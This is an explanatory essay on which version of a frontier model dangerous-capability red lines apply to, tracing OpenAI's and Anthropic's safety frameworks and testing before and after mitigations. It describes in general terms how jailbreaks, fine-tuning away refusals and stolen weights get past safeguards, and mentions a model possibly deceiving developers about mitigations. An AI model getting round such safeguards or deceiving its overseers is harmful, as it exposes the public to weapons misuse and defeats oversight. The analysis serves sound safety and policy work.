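# Which version of an AI model a dangerous-capability red line applies to

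## What changes between a trained model and the product people use

In AI governance, a red line is a stated level of dangerous capability or risk that triggers duties or forbids an action when a model reaches it. Typical examples are a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or one that could break into well-defended computer systems on its own. Most existing red lines come from the companies that build the models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that twelve developers had published policies for severe risks by December 2025 and that nine of them set thresholds of dangerous capability. ("Frontier" here means the most capable general-purpose models.) California law now requires large developers to define such thresholds, and a European Union code of practice asks the companies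 that sign it to do the same.

Most of these documents refer only to "the model". But by the time a product launches, a company usually has several versions of the model, including one that will answer anything and one that refuses dangerous requests. Their scores on the same test of weapons-related biology can differ by tens of points. A claim that a model has or hasn't crossed a red line therefore means little until someone specifies which version was tested.

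### From pretraining to release

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Most of the information the finished model has about virology or software flaws comes from this stage. But a freshly pretrained network may well follow a test question with another question instead of an answer, because exam papers list questions one after another. A low score at this point is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information.

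Throughout training, the developer also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights (the billions of adjustable numbers that make up the network) at one moment. Companies sometimes call them snapshots in system cards, the safety reports they publish alongside their models. Testers do not always get the final checkpoint. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, most results come from the final snapshots, but the expert trials on biological weapons used an earlier version. Anthropic expected the two versions to have similar abilities but did not compare them directly.

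The developer next trains the model to follow instructions. Stopping there produces a helpful-only model, which does not refuse harmful instructions and which companies use mainly for testing. Scores tend to rise at this step because knowledge already in the weights becomes usable. How far they rise depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools and training to bring out a model's full ability. A model with a code interpreter and hours to work may solve a problem that it fails without them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, treats its capability results as lower bounds because more prompting, longer runs or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) might have revealed more.

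Refusal training then produces the safety-trained model, which declines harmful requests but has no outside filter yet. From this stage on, a low score is ambiguous because a refusal looks like a wrong answer. One of the tests that OpenAI gave Astra has 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge involved in creating a biological threat. The threshold of concern is 80%, based on the performance of human experts, and Astra scored 63.33%. But it refused or sidestepped many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90.00%. That works out to 38 questions answered correctly, 16 refused or sidestepped, and 6 answered wrong. Astra's ability on this test presumably lies between the two scores. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra on biology, excludes refused questions from its counts. That method would give 38 out of 44 here, or about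 86%, which is also above the threshold.

Refusal training is one example of a mitigation (developers often write "safeguard"), which is any measure, in training or around the model, meant to prevent harm. Another is a classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks or redirects dangerous ones. A classifier doesn't change the original model's weights or knowledge, but with one switched on, that model fails the virology test because its answers never reach the person asking. In Anthropic's consumer apps, a request that triggers one of Fable 5's new classifiers goes to an older model, so part of any score from those apps comes from the older model.

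The deployed system is the product people use, including its weights, classifiers, access rules and monitoring. Under trusted access, a company gives vetted users a version with fewer mitigations, so two customers can get very different answers from the same weights. A test result is hard to interpret without knowing the mitigation state, which is the set of mitigations in force when someone tests or uses the model. SecureBio tested Astra's capabilities with the classifiers off. OpenAI's own tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, also left out the production safeguards, so they measured only one layer of the protection a real attacker would face.

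Some companies publish their models' weights. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model, and can leave out the classifiers. The refusals are also fairly easy to remove. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, retrained open Llama 3 models to be helpful-only and found far fewer refusals, with no loss of accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry. Developers can estimate the worst case with a harsher version of this experiment, called malicious fine-tuning, in which they retrain their own model to remove its refusals or raise a dangerous skill. Theft of the weights has much the same effect as publishing them, so *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, pairs mitigations against misuse of the product with security measures against theft.

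A company can also use a model internally before releasing it to the public, or without ever releasing it. This is called internal deployment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the most advanced systems are often deployed internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make these decisions than about how they decide on public releases. Testing the public product does not show what staff can do with an internal version that has fewer filters.

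### Triggers and prohibitions

A capability threshold is a red line defined by what a model can do, rather than by how much computing power went into it or how much harm is expected from it. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines these thresholds as capabilities at which a model may pose unacceptable risk "absent mitigation measures".

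Some red lines trigger duties, such as tighter security or new classifiers, and the company may go ahead once it has met them. Others forbid training or release. Ziosi and colleagues find both kinds in company policies. They give Meta as an example of the "do not release" or "stop development" kind, and Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of a series of levels, each of which triggers particular protections. The distinction is not strict, because Meta's policy, in the passage that METR quotes, stops development only if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk.

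There is a good reason to apply a trigger to the model before mitigations. If it were applied afterwards, a developer could add filters that bring the score below the line, and would then no longer be required to have those filters.

A limit on acceptable risk, by contrast, applies to the risk that remains after mitigations. Risk managers call this residual risk, and they call the level before mitigations inherent risk. The American standard for airliners, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, is that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. That standard applies to the aircraft as it flies, with its safety systems. For applications it classes as high-risk, the European Union's AI Act also requires that the residual risk be "judged to be acceptable", as cited in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*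 (2024).

Prohibitions on training are awkward to enforce because no product exists yet. Enforcers can test only checkpoints, and a checkpoint that crosses the line shows that the developer has already violated the prohibition.

Some written thresholds also mix ability with refusal. Microsoft's policy, again as METR quotes it, puts a model in the lowest band for weapons risk if it "either does not respond" to questions about such attacks or offers only public information. Read literally, a model with expert knowledge and perfect refusals belongs in that band. (Microsoft also commits to drawing out a model's full capabilities in testing, which pulls in the opposite direction.)

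### One test, four verdicts

In this example with invented numbers, a test measures how much a model helps with biological weapons on a scale from 0 to 100, and the threshold is 50. The helpful-only model scores 70. The safety-trained model scores 15 because it declines most of the questions and answers only the few that look harmless. The deployed system, with classifiers on, scores 2. If the company publishes the weights, outsiders can retrain a copy to remove the refusals and add some biology training, which brings its score to 72, slightly above the helpful-only model's.

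Now take a rule that everyone would summarize as "no release at 50 or above" and write it out in four ways.

| Wording | Version that counts | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release if the model reaches 50 without mitigations | Helpful-only model | 70 | Release forbidden |
| No release if the model reaches 50 after its safety training | Safety-trained model | 15 | Release allowed |
| No release if users of the product can reach 50 | Deployed system | 2 | Release allowed |
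| No release if outsiders could retrain what they receive to reach 50 | Retrained open-weight copy | 72 | Publishing the weights forbidden |

Under the last wording, the company could still offer the model through its own servers, as long as it does not let customers retrain it there. The 72 would then occur only if someone stole the weights.

A rule that forbids release "if the model reaches 50", without specifying which version, could refer to any row, and a company that wants to launch has an obvious reason to prefer the second or third. The standard labels help only partly. Pre-mitigation means measured without the mitigations against harmful use, which is the 70. Post-mitigation means measured with them in place, and the definition that Bowen and colleagues use covers both refusal training and filters, so the 15 and the 2 both qualify. The ambiguity doesn't affect the result here, since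 both scores are far below 50. If the safety-trained model had scored 55, whether the rule forbade release would depend on which post-mitigation score counted.

If the first wording were a trigger instead ("add safeguards before release if the model reaches 50 without mitigations"), the same version would still score 70, but the company would then add its refusal training and classifiers and release a product that scores 2.

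### Estimating residual risk

The simplest estimate of residual risk multiplies two quantities:

residual risk = chance that the mitigations fail × harm the capability then allows

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a determined attacker with free use of the model would cause 1,000 units of harm on average, and that the mitigations fail against one such attacker in a hundred. The residual risk is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 units per attacker. Publishing the weights raises the chance of failure to roughly 1, and the risk to roughly 1,000. A weaker model that allows only 20 units of harm, released with no protection, has a residual risk of 20, twice that of the stronger model behind its filters. This is the basic argument for deciding releases on residual risk rather than capability, and it's a decent one if the 0.01 is right.

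The failure rate, 0.01 in this example, is hard to know. Testers estimate it by trying to break the mitigations, but Bowen and colleagues say these tests give only a lower bound on the harm an attacker might cause, because new jailbreaks keep appearing. The harm figure rests on a capability score that is also a lower bound, so both factors can easily be too low at once. If the true failure rate is 0.05 and the true harm is 2,000, the residual risk is 100, ten times the first answer. Aviation regulators can check their estimates against long records of failures, and the Frontier Model Forum cites the lack of such records for AI as one reason risk limits are difficult to set.

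The formula also doesn't specify how many attackers there are, and it treats their chances of success as independent, although one published jailbreak raises the odds for all of them. The version above covers misuse of the product, so it leaves out weight theft, internal use, and harm from a model's own actions without an attacker. It also doesn't subtract what the attacker could have done without the model. It can only include scenarios that somebody has thought of. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes risk models covering all possible scenarios as extremely difficult to develop, and recommends starting with a limited number. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can make uncertain estimates look more precise than they are. One remedy is a safety margin, which sets the limit low enough to absorb such errors, but they find that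 company policies often have none.

### Why there may be no clean "before" version

Applying a rule about a model's score without mitigations requires a version without mitigations, which the developer may not have. Bowen and colleagues note that developers may train for several goals together, including refusal, rather than training for helpfulness first and adding refusals afterwards. In that case, no saved checkpoint is both fully helpful and free of refusals, so someone has to build a helpful-only model specially.

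Safety work can also start during pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models given safety measures earlier in pretraining complied better with harmless requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes alignment improvements ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in the last phase of training. Alignment is broader than refusal, but the same difficulty applies. If the pretraining data itself is part of the mitigation, a true "before" version would require a second pretraining run.

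The cheaper route is to train the refusals out of an existing model, but this doesn't always remove all of them. Bowen and colleagues report that models Meta described as tested "without guardrails" still refused some requests. Anthropic found a handful of transcripts in which the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 reasoned about whether to refuse a dangerous biology task. The model then did the work, and Anthropic thought the effect on Anthropic's own conclusions was small.

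Extra training can change a model's abilities as well as what it refuses to do. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, OpenAI's helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the main model scored 0.40. On a test of predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the main model 0.42. The thresholds were 0.60 and 0.75, so these gaps didn't affect whether either model reached them, but they would matter for a model close to a threshold. For the protein test, OpenAI reported whichever score was higher.

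## OpenAI's risk scores before and after mitigations, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI first tried to deal with the problem of versions in its 2023 policy on catastrophic risks, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The framework called for giving every model a pre-mitigation score and a post-mitigation score in each of four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), persuasion, and model autonomy (a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself or do AI research without human help). Each score was low, medium, high or critical.

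In the weapons category, a model rated low is about as useful as a textbook or a search engine, and one rated medium gives real help to experts. With a model rated high, someone who has taken an introductory biology course could make a known weapon, or an expert could make a new kind. With a model rated critical, anyone could make a known weapon. OpenAI called its definitions speculative and expected to refine them.

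For the pre-mitigation score, OpenAI planned to test the "worst known case" by prompting the model as skilfully as possible and testing copies fine-tuned for the particular misuse, all without mitigations. It would repeat the tests during training, including whenever effective computing power had more than doubled. The post-mitigation score came from running the same tests with mitigations in place. But OpenAI's list of mitigations included restricting release to trusted users, and it's not obvious how a test of the model, such as a virology quiz, could measure the effect of that restriction.

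### Which score governed which decision

| Decision | Score that counted | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the model | Post-mitigation | Medium or below in every category |
| Developing it further | Post-mitigation | High or below in every category |
| Hardening security against theft | Pre-mitigation | Required at high or critical in any category |

OpenAI based its security requirements on the pre-mitigation score because someone who steals the weights can run the model without OpenAI's filters and monitoring. If a model scored critical before mitigations, OpenAI also wanted "dependable evidence" that it would not start critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

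Suppose OpenAI had applied the rules to a model, M, that scored high on weapons and medium on everything else before mitigations. OpenAI would have had to harden its security and could not yet have released M, but it could have kept developing M even with no mitigations, because high was within the limit for development. Suppose it then trained M to refuse dangerous biology questions and repeated the tests. If M refused most of the questions and its weapons score fell to medium, OpenAI could have released it.

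Suppose OpenAI keeps training M and forecasts that its hacking ability will reach critical within six months. By then OpenAI needs mitigations that lower the cybersecurity score to high. With them, it can keep training M but can't release it. But OpenAI also suggested that limiting release to trusted parties might be an effective mitigation. If the company's leadership accepted that limiting access to an approved list of security firms lowered the score to medium, those firms could have M. The rules would then allow a model with critical hacking ability to be used outside the company, because limiting access can lower the score without changing the model's weights.

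The development rule drew the sharpest early criticism. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, welcomed the pre-mitigation scores because someone could steal the model, or the model might act during training or deceive its developers about whether the mitigations had worked. But he objected strongly to counting mitigations at the critical level during development. He thought a model should never reach that level, even in training, and that OpenAI should stop when further work might raise the pre-mitigation score that far. His objection is strong for autonomy and hacking, where a model might do damage before anyone has applied a filter. It is weaker for weapons knowledge, where harm mostly depends on a person asking for the information, as Mowshowitz partly concedes.

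### What the two scores measured in practice

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group rated the model before mitigations as borderline medium risk for persuasion and low risk in the other categories. The highest category rating set the overall rating, so GPT-4o was rated medium. That was already within the limit for release, so a second score after mitigations could not have changed the decision.

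Bowen and colleagues singled out the system card for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, as the most complete disclosure by a leading developer because it gave results on weapons tests before and after mitigations, along with the methods. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, however, Mowshowitz complained that the tests had largely not used the released model, and that the scores were too low to believe even for a weaker, earlier checkpoint. A comparison on an earlier checkpoint can still show the effect of refusals, but it doesn't give the released model's score before or after mitigations.

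OpenAI (2025) was more explicit about versions in its system card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. The card also includes some results for o1. Most tests used the launched checkpoint, but outside testers' attempts to provoke harmful answers and two persuasion tests with human subjects used a near-final checkpoint with slightly less post-training. "Pre-mitigation" meant a separate helpful-only model that OpenAI used for research, and "post-mitigation" meant a model with the safety training needed for launch.

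OpenAI's "before" and "after" scores both seem to come from models with some, but not all, of its mitigations in place. OpenAI lists filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data as a mitigation, but it describes the pre-mitigation models as differing in their post-training, so they had presumably been trained on filtered data too. It defines the "after" version by its safety training, although its list of mitigations also includes classifiers and live monitoring.

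Refusals had a large effect on some tests and none on others. In long written questions about making a biological weapon, the pre-mitigation o3-mini passed OpenAI's marker on four of the five stages, from acquiring the agent to releasing it, while the post-mitigation version reliably refused. In another test, 46 biologists compared the models' answers with those of human experts. OpenAI left out the post-mitigation models' overall win rates because those models kept refusing at certain stages. Ten specialists in nuclear and radiological weapons held 123 conversations with the pre-mitigation model and at first rated eight of them high, though later reviewers downgraded all eight. The post-mitigation model refused most of the same prompts, and all its answers were rated low.

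The success rate for ordering synthetic DNA through a web browser fell the most, from 92% before mitigations to 0% after. OpenAI doesn't explain the drop, but the model probably refused after mitigations, because both versions downloaded part of an Ebola virus sequence 92% of the time. Without the special browsing software, neither version ever placed the order. So a 0% in this table can mean that the model refused or that it lacked the right tool.

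Some scores were higher after mitigations than before. On repairing faulty laboratory protocols, o3-mini scored 18% before mitigations and 23% after. On the Ebola download without the browsing software, o1 scored 83% in both versions, while its predecessor o1-preview scored 0% before and 100% after. With only about ten attempts per task, much of this could be noise, or it could reflect training differences unrelated to safety. Still, nobody could safely treat the pre-mitigation score as a ceiling. The post-mitigation o1 also scored highest of any model, at 59%, on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, so refusals evidently gave little protection there.

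The Safety Advisory Group officially rated o3-mini medium for weapons, persuasion and autonomy and low for cybersecurity, both before and after mitigations, "to err on the side of caution". OpenAI's public scorecard showed a single rating per category, next to two rules about post-mitigation scores. The caution was sensible, since a model that refuses a plain request may comply with a cleverer one, but it meant that the post-mitigation ratings added no information to the pre-mitigation ones.

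### An outside experiment with both measurements

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues argued that every company should publish test results from both before and after mitigations. Their review of disclosures found OpenAI's practice unusual. Google reported only post-mitigation tests for Gemini 1.5, and said that refusals had increased without giving rates. Anthropic did the reverse, testing "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for weapons knowledge without specifying how low the refusal rates were. Meta publicly described its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 in one sentence, which didn't specify the version tested. Alibaba reported a cursory check of refusals, and DeepSeek's V3 model card had no safety evaluation. Outside testers, including METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute, mostly had access only to post-mitigation models.

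The paper's small experiment on four models best illustrates the case for publishing both. The researchers had no pre-mitigation versions, so they estimated capability with WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons. The questions look harmless enough that released models almost never refuse them. To measure willingness, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests a poisoner might type. They kept the 39 that a screening model marked as unsafe, and an automated grader judged whether each model complied.

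| Model | Chemistry accuracy | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Both accuracy and compliance figures are needed to compare the models. o1 is similar to GPT-4o in accuracy and to Gemini in compliance, but a successful jailbreak or theft of o1 could give away much more than one of Gemini. If the highest tolerable accuracy is 60%, the paper advises that o1 could be offered through OpenAI's servers with its weights well guarded, that GPT-4o needed stronger mitigations before any release, and that the other two might be safe even as open-weight models. If the limit is 80%, all four might be fit for release, but GPT-4o's compliance would be a warning about its successors.

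The last piece of advice, about Claude and Gemini, is hard to accept on this evidence. Quiz accuracy gives only a lower bound on capability, and with 400 questions the sampling error is about five points either way, which puts Claude's 55% close to the line. The compliance figures rest on only 39 questions. GPT-4o's 50% is clearly higher than the rest, but the gaps between the other three are not meaningful. GPT-4o also wrote the requests, which might have made it more willing to answer them. The researchers used no jailbreaks, so the second column measures how the models respond to plain requests more than it measures robustness. The paper recommends testing robustness separately and presents the case study as an illustration, with arbitrary limits.

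The results for the retrained Llama models, in their appendix, are another reason for caution. Retraining Llama 3.1 70B on just 55 harmful requests with detailed answers cut its refusals of the open-ended chemistry requests from 46% to 8%, yet its accuracy on them stayed at 15%. A smaller Llama model was graded as refusing 84% of these requests and answering 18% correctly, which adds up to more than 100%. The researchers attributed such inconsistencies to the automated grader and trusted the open-ended scores less than the multiple-choice ones.

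A company can reasonably argue that it doesn't need to score a model both before and after mitigations, because it needs only one sound reason to think a release is safe. If the model can't do anything dangerous, its refusals don't matter, and if its safeguards hold, its hidden abilities matter much less. Bowen and colleagues answer that the second measurement is also useful for planning. Testing refusals in a harmless model can reveal weaknesses while they are still easy to fix, and finding a strong hidden capability helps a company decide how closely to guard the weights. This seems a good reason to run both tests, but a weaker reason to rate each on the same four-point scale.

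### The April 2025 rewrite

A few weeks later, OpenAI dropped the post-mitigation score. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the four levels with two thresholds, High and Critical, both defined by capability. High means the model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical means the model opens a new route to such harm, with no ready precedent. In biology, for instance, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021.

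The thresholds cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and made nuclear and radiological risks a subject for research.

OpenAI is now fairly explicit about which version counts. It aims to estimate what an attacker could extract from the model it plans to release, so it tests at the highest settings, with the best available tools, and with a variant that has "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" on the relevant tests. If it plans to publish the weights, it should also test fine-tuned versions, as OpenAI later did for the open-weight gpt-oss models. The results go into a Capabilities Report, which the Safety Advisory Group uses to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold.

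OpenAI now calls mitigations "safeguards" and covers them in a separate Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways a given release could lead to severe harm, matches each one with safeguards, gives evidence that the safeguards work, and assesses the remaining risk. For misuse, OpenAI might argue that users can't get past the model's refusals, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to go ahead with the release, and the company's leadership decides.

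Before OpenAI releases a model at High, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For self-improvement, the specific requirements at High cover only security. At Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it intends to release the model. In April 2025 it had not yet worked out what the development safeguards should be, and it promised to halt further development of any model at Critical until it had specified a standard.

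M, the hypothetical model, would now be rated High in biology from its first capability test. Refusal training would no longer lower that rating, and OpenAI would have to argue in a Safeguards Report that the refusals and other safeguards were good enough. When M's hacking ability reached Critical, development would stop until OpenAI had written the missing standard. On paper, this is stricter than the 2023 rule, which would have let development continue if mitigations brought M down to high, but OpenAI writes the new standard itself.

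OpenAI announced the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), giving as its main reason that safeguards matter more in the real world as models improve. It also wanted thresholds that map onto specific commitments, and it said in the framework that the "low" and "medium" levels had played no operational part in the work. OpenAI was most direct in the change log, where it rejected "the flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model".

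### What OpenAI gained and lost by dropping the second score

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety policies, makes the same criticism in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He calls the old method "totally inadequate" because safeguards usually work when someone simply asks a dangerous question but fail against a jailbreak. For example, o3-mini's fall from 92% to 0% on the DNA order shows what happens when a user doesn't try to get around the refusal, but the people OpenAI worries about would try. Version 2 calls for evidence of how well safeguards withstand such attempts, such as how much effort expert attackers need to break through.

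Stein-Perlman doubts that one kind of suggested evidence, counts of jailbreaks in past products, could reveal much about a skilled team attacking a new model. His larger complaint is that OpenAI never specifies how much assurance is enough. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" fits any level of danger and could justify almost any decision. The old limit of medium was crude and OpenAI measured it badly, but an outsider could at least have checked it. OpenAI also promised in 2023 that independent auditors would check its scores, a commitment Stein-Perlman says it ignored. Under version 2, OpenAI offers outside testing when it judges that a release warrants it.

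In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz regrets the loss of the low and medium levels. He argues that they helped people compare models and see danger coming, and that the old chart presented them clearly. The headline finding of OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new rules, is that neither model reached High in any category. By contrast, the earlier o3-mini card showed that the model was the first to move from low to medium on autonomy. Under version 2, a model can go from useless to almost High without any change in its official status, although the individual test scores may still reveal the increase.

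The new labels also caused confusion about whether OpenAI had loosened its rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate precautions, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above medium, but the old limit applied to the score after mitigations. In 2023 OpenAI could release a model that was high before mitigations and medium after them, and in 2025 it could release a High model with adequate safeguards. The same model with the same filters could therefore have been announced as medium in 2023 and as High in 2025, because the label had moved from the protected model to the unprotected one. Mowshowitz concludes that for High models this is "not a functional change", even though a few lines earlier he calls the new rules a large retreat. He objects that OpenAI had now written down which safeguards it considered adequate,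 and he thought they weren't.

His two points can both be true. The permission to release is much the same, but using it now depends on the judgment of people inside the company instead of a bad measurement. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* goes further, arguing that OpenAI doesn't strictly commit itself even to running the evaluations. It says the chief executive decides who carries them out, with what resources, and whether they happen at all.

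Mowshowitz also proposes that a rating include its assumptions, a change that would have suited either version. For example, a model might be rated medium if customers cannot fine-tune it, certain safeguards are running, and the available tools are no better than those in the test. When an assumption fails, the rating should lapse and the company should test again. Version 2 partly does this by committing OpenAI to a new assessment when a significant change, such as opening a model to fine-tuning or publishing its weights, makes the old reports out of date.

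### Company reporting since the rewrite

In July 2025, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues) still found that most companies reported only one kind of result. The review covers much the same models as the March paper, and parts of it were already out of date. It describes OpenAI as still promising a safety report on its deep research product, but in April OpenAI had listed that product among the releases whose findings it had published.

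Two companies' 2026 system cards are better on this point. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports scores for both a helpful-only version and the main model on some biology tests, and it covers jailbreaks separately. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also draws on a helpful-only version. Neither company has gone back to the 2023 format of two ratings on one scale, which probably matters little given what the second rating measured. Both companies are among the more forthcoming, so their cards are a poor guide to whether the rest of the industry has followed.

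OpenAI is meanwhile replacing version 2. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In April 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. But news of the rewrite came only after OpenAI had warned, earlier in August, that Astra might reach Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed that rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*.

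## Anthropic's rule of testing models without harmlessness training

Anthropic began reporting on capabilities and safeguards separately in October 2024, about six months before OpenAI did. A Capability Report covered what a model could do, and a Safeguards Report covered how well the company had protected it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when the company released Claude Opus 4, also specified which version of a model to use in capability tests.

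The policy was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. Each standard had a deployment part to guard against misuse and a security part to guard against theft of the model's weights. ASL-2 was the baseline and included training the model to refuse harmful requests. A model needed both parts of the stricter ASL-3 if it reached the CBRN-3 threshold, meaning it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The next threshold, CBRN-4, was for models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states.

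### The version that counted toward a threshold

Under section 3.2 of the policy, Anthropic had to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible. It therefore had to test models "without safety mechanisms (such as harmlessness training) that could obscure these capabilities". Harmlessness training is Anthropic's name for training that, among other things, teaches a model to refuse. An attacker with a good jailbreak or stolen weights gets a model much closer to the helpful-only model than to the product.

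At a minimum, Anthropic had to fine-tune the test model to follow instructions, use tools, and refuse as little as possible. It also had to consider how much a realistic attacker could gain from expert prompting, further fine-tuning, or scaffolding (software that lets a model run tools and work through a task in steps).

Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold. If it couldn't, it had to add protections as though the model had crossed the threshold, even without proof that the model was dangerous. To make this case, it had to map the most likely routes to harm, give strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills, explain why the model failed the tests, and informally forecast how much the results might improve before the next round. A model that refused to answer the questions could fail the tests even if it had the skills, so Anthropic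 could make its case far too easily.

The model also had to be below the threshold by a margin. Anthropic explained in footnote 6 that a customer might modify the model through one of Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, or a thief might improve a stolen copy in the months after testing. To use invented numbers, if the threshold were 50, a helpful-only model that scored 45 would be too close if a moderately resourced group could be expected to add 8 points within six months. The rule therefore applied partly to hypothetical versions that other people might make later.

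Anthropic conceded in the same footnote that estimating these future gains was very difficult. Its first policy, from 2023, had set a sixfold scaling buffer between the tested model and the threshold. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under that policy, it found that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step. It considered the risk from these lapses minimal, and replaced the sixfold buffer with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers and forecast informally. The change reflected the uncertainty in the science, but it left outsiders without a numerical margin to check.

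### A separate test for the deployed system

If a model needed ASL-3 protections, Anthropic had to test the system that users would reach. Section 4.1 of the policy required testers to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to consistently extract information that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophic harm compared with other available tools. Anthropic also had to use several layers of safeguards, find and fix jailbreaks quickly, monitor the system after release, and show that copies running on other companies' servers met the same criteria.

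Passing this test did not change the capability assessment. A model that could help a novice build a weapon still needed ASL-3, however good its classifiers were. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, by contrast, a mitigation could lower the model's score.

A separate clause on trusted access let Anthropic give vetted users a version with reduced safeguards if other controls, such as secure access, monitoring, record-keeping and incident-response plans, provided "equivalent levels of assurance". In effect, a laboratory's less restricted version could pass because Anthropic knew who was using it and could see what they did, whereas a public product could pass if experts failed to break it. This is a more natural way to handle approved customers than treating approval as a change in what the model can do, although there is no common scale for comparing vetting with a classifier.

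The policy did not outright ban publishing the weights of a dangerous model. But Anthropic acknowledged in footnote 10 that fine-tuning probably makes safeguards easy to bypass or remove, so the tests of the deployed system might be "difficult or impossible" to pass if it released the weights or let untrusted users fine-tune the model without moderation. For a model over CBRN-3, this comes close to a ban. The standard also required monitoring and quick repairs, which Anthropic can't apply to a copy on someone else's computer.

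The security part of ASL-3 covered theft of the model by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, but not by state programs that specifically target Anthropic or the ten or so other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic left them out because further capability tests should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully help groups that capable. Those tests also had to be run on a model without harmlessness training. A misleadingly low score could therefore have led Anthropic both to miss a threshold and to protect the weights against too few attackers.

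Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the list. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's main worry about novices and weapons was that many people would gain access to an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak (one that works reliably across many dangerous questions) was more likely than theft to give them that access.

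### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 decision

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, in May 2025 alongside the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It tested several snapshots of each model from different points in training, including helpful-only versions, versions that had been through broad safety training, and the final release candidates. It generally repeated every evaluation on every snapshot. The executives who made the decision received a report with the scores from all the snapshots, while the public system card gave the final model's results unless it specified otherwise.

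Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. Opus 4 was substantially better than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at tasks related to acquiring viruses, and its behavior in sessions with expert testers was more concerning. Several outside partners said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Sonnet 4 had improved less and stayed under ASL-2. Anthropic did rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 protections.

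Anthropic presented the decision as a precaution, noting that its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. This slightly understates the policy, because section 3.3 already required the company to upgrade if it couldn't show that the model was safely below the threshold. The test results were also not the only cause. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 to give its next most advanced model the new protections, even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary. The episode is good evidence that the policy made Anthropic build safeguards early, but weaker evidence that a particular score on a particular snapshot forced the decision.

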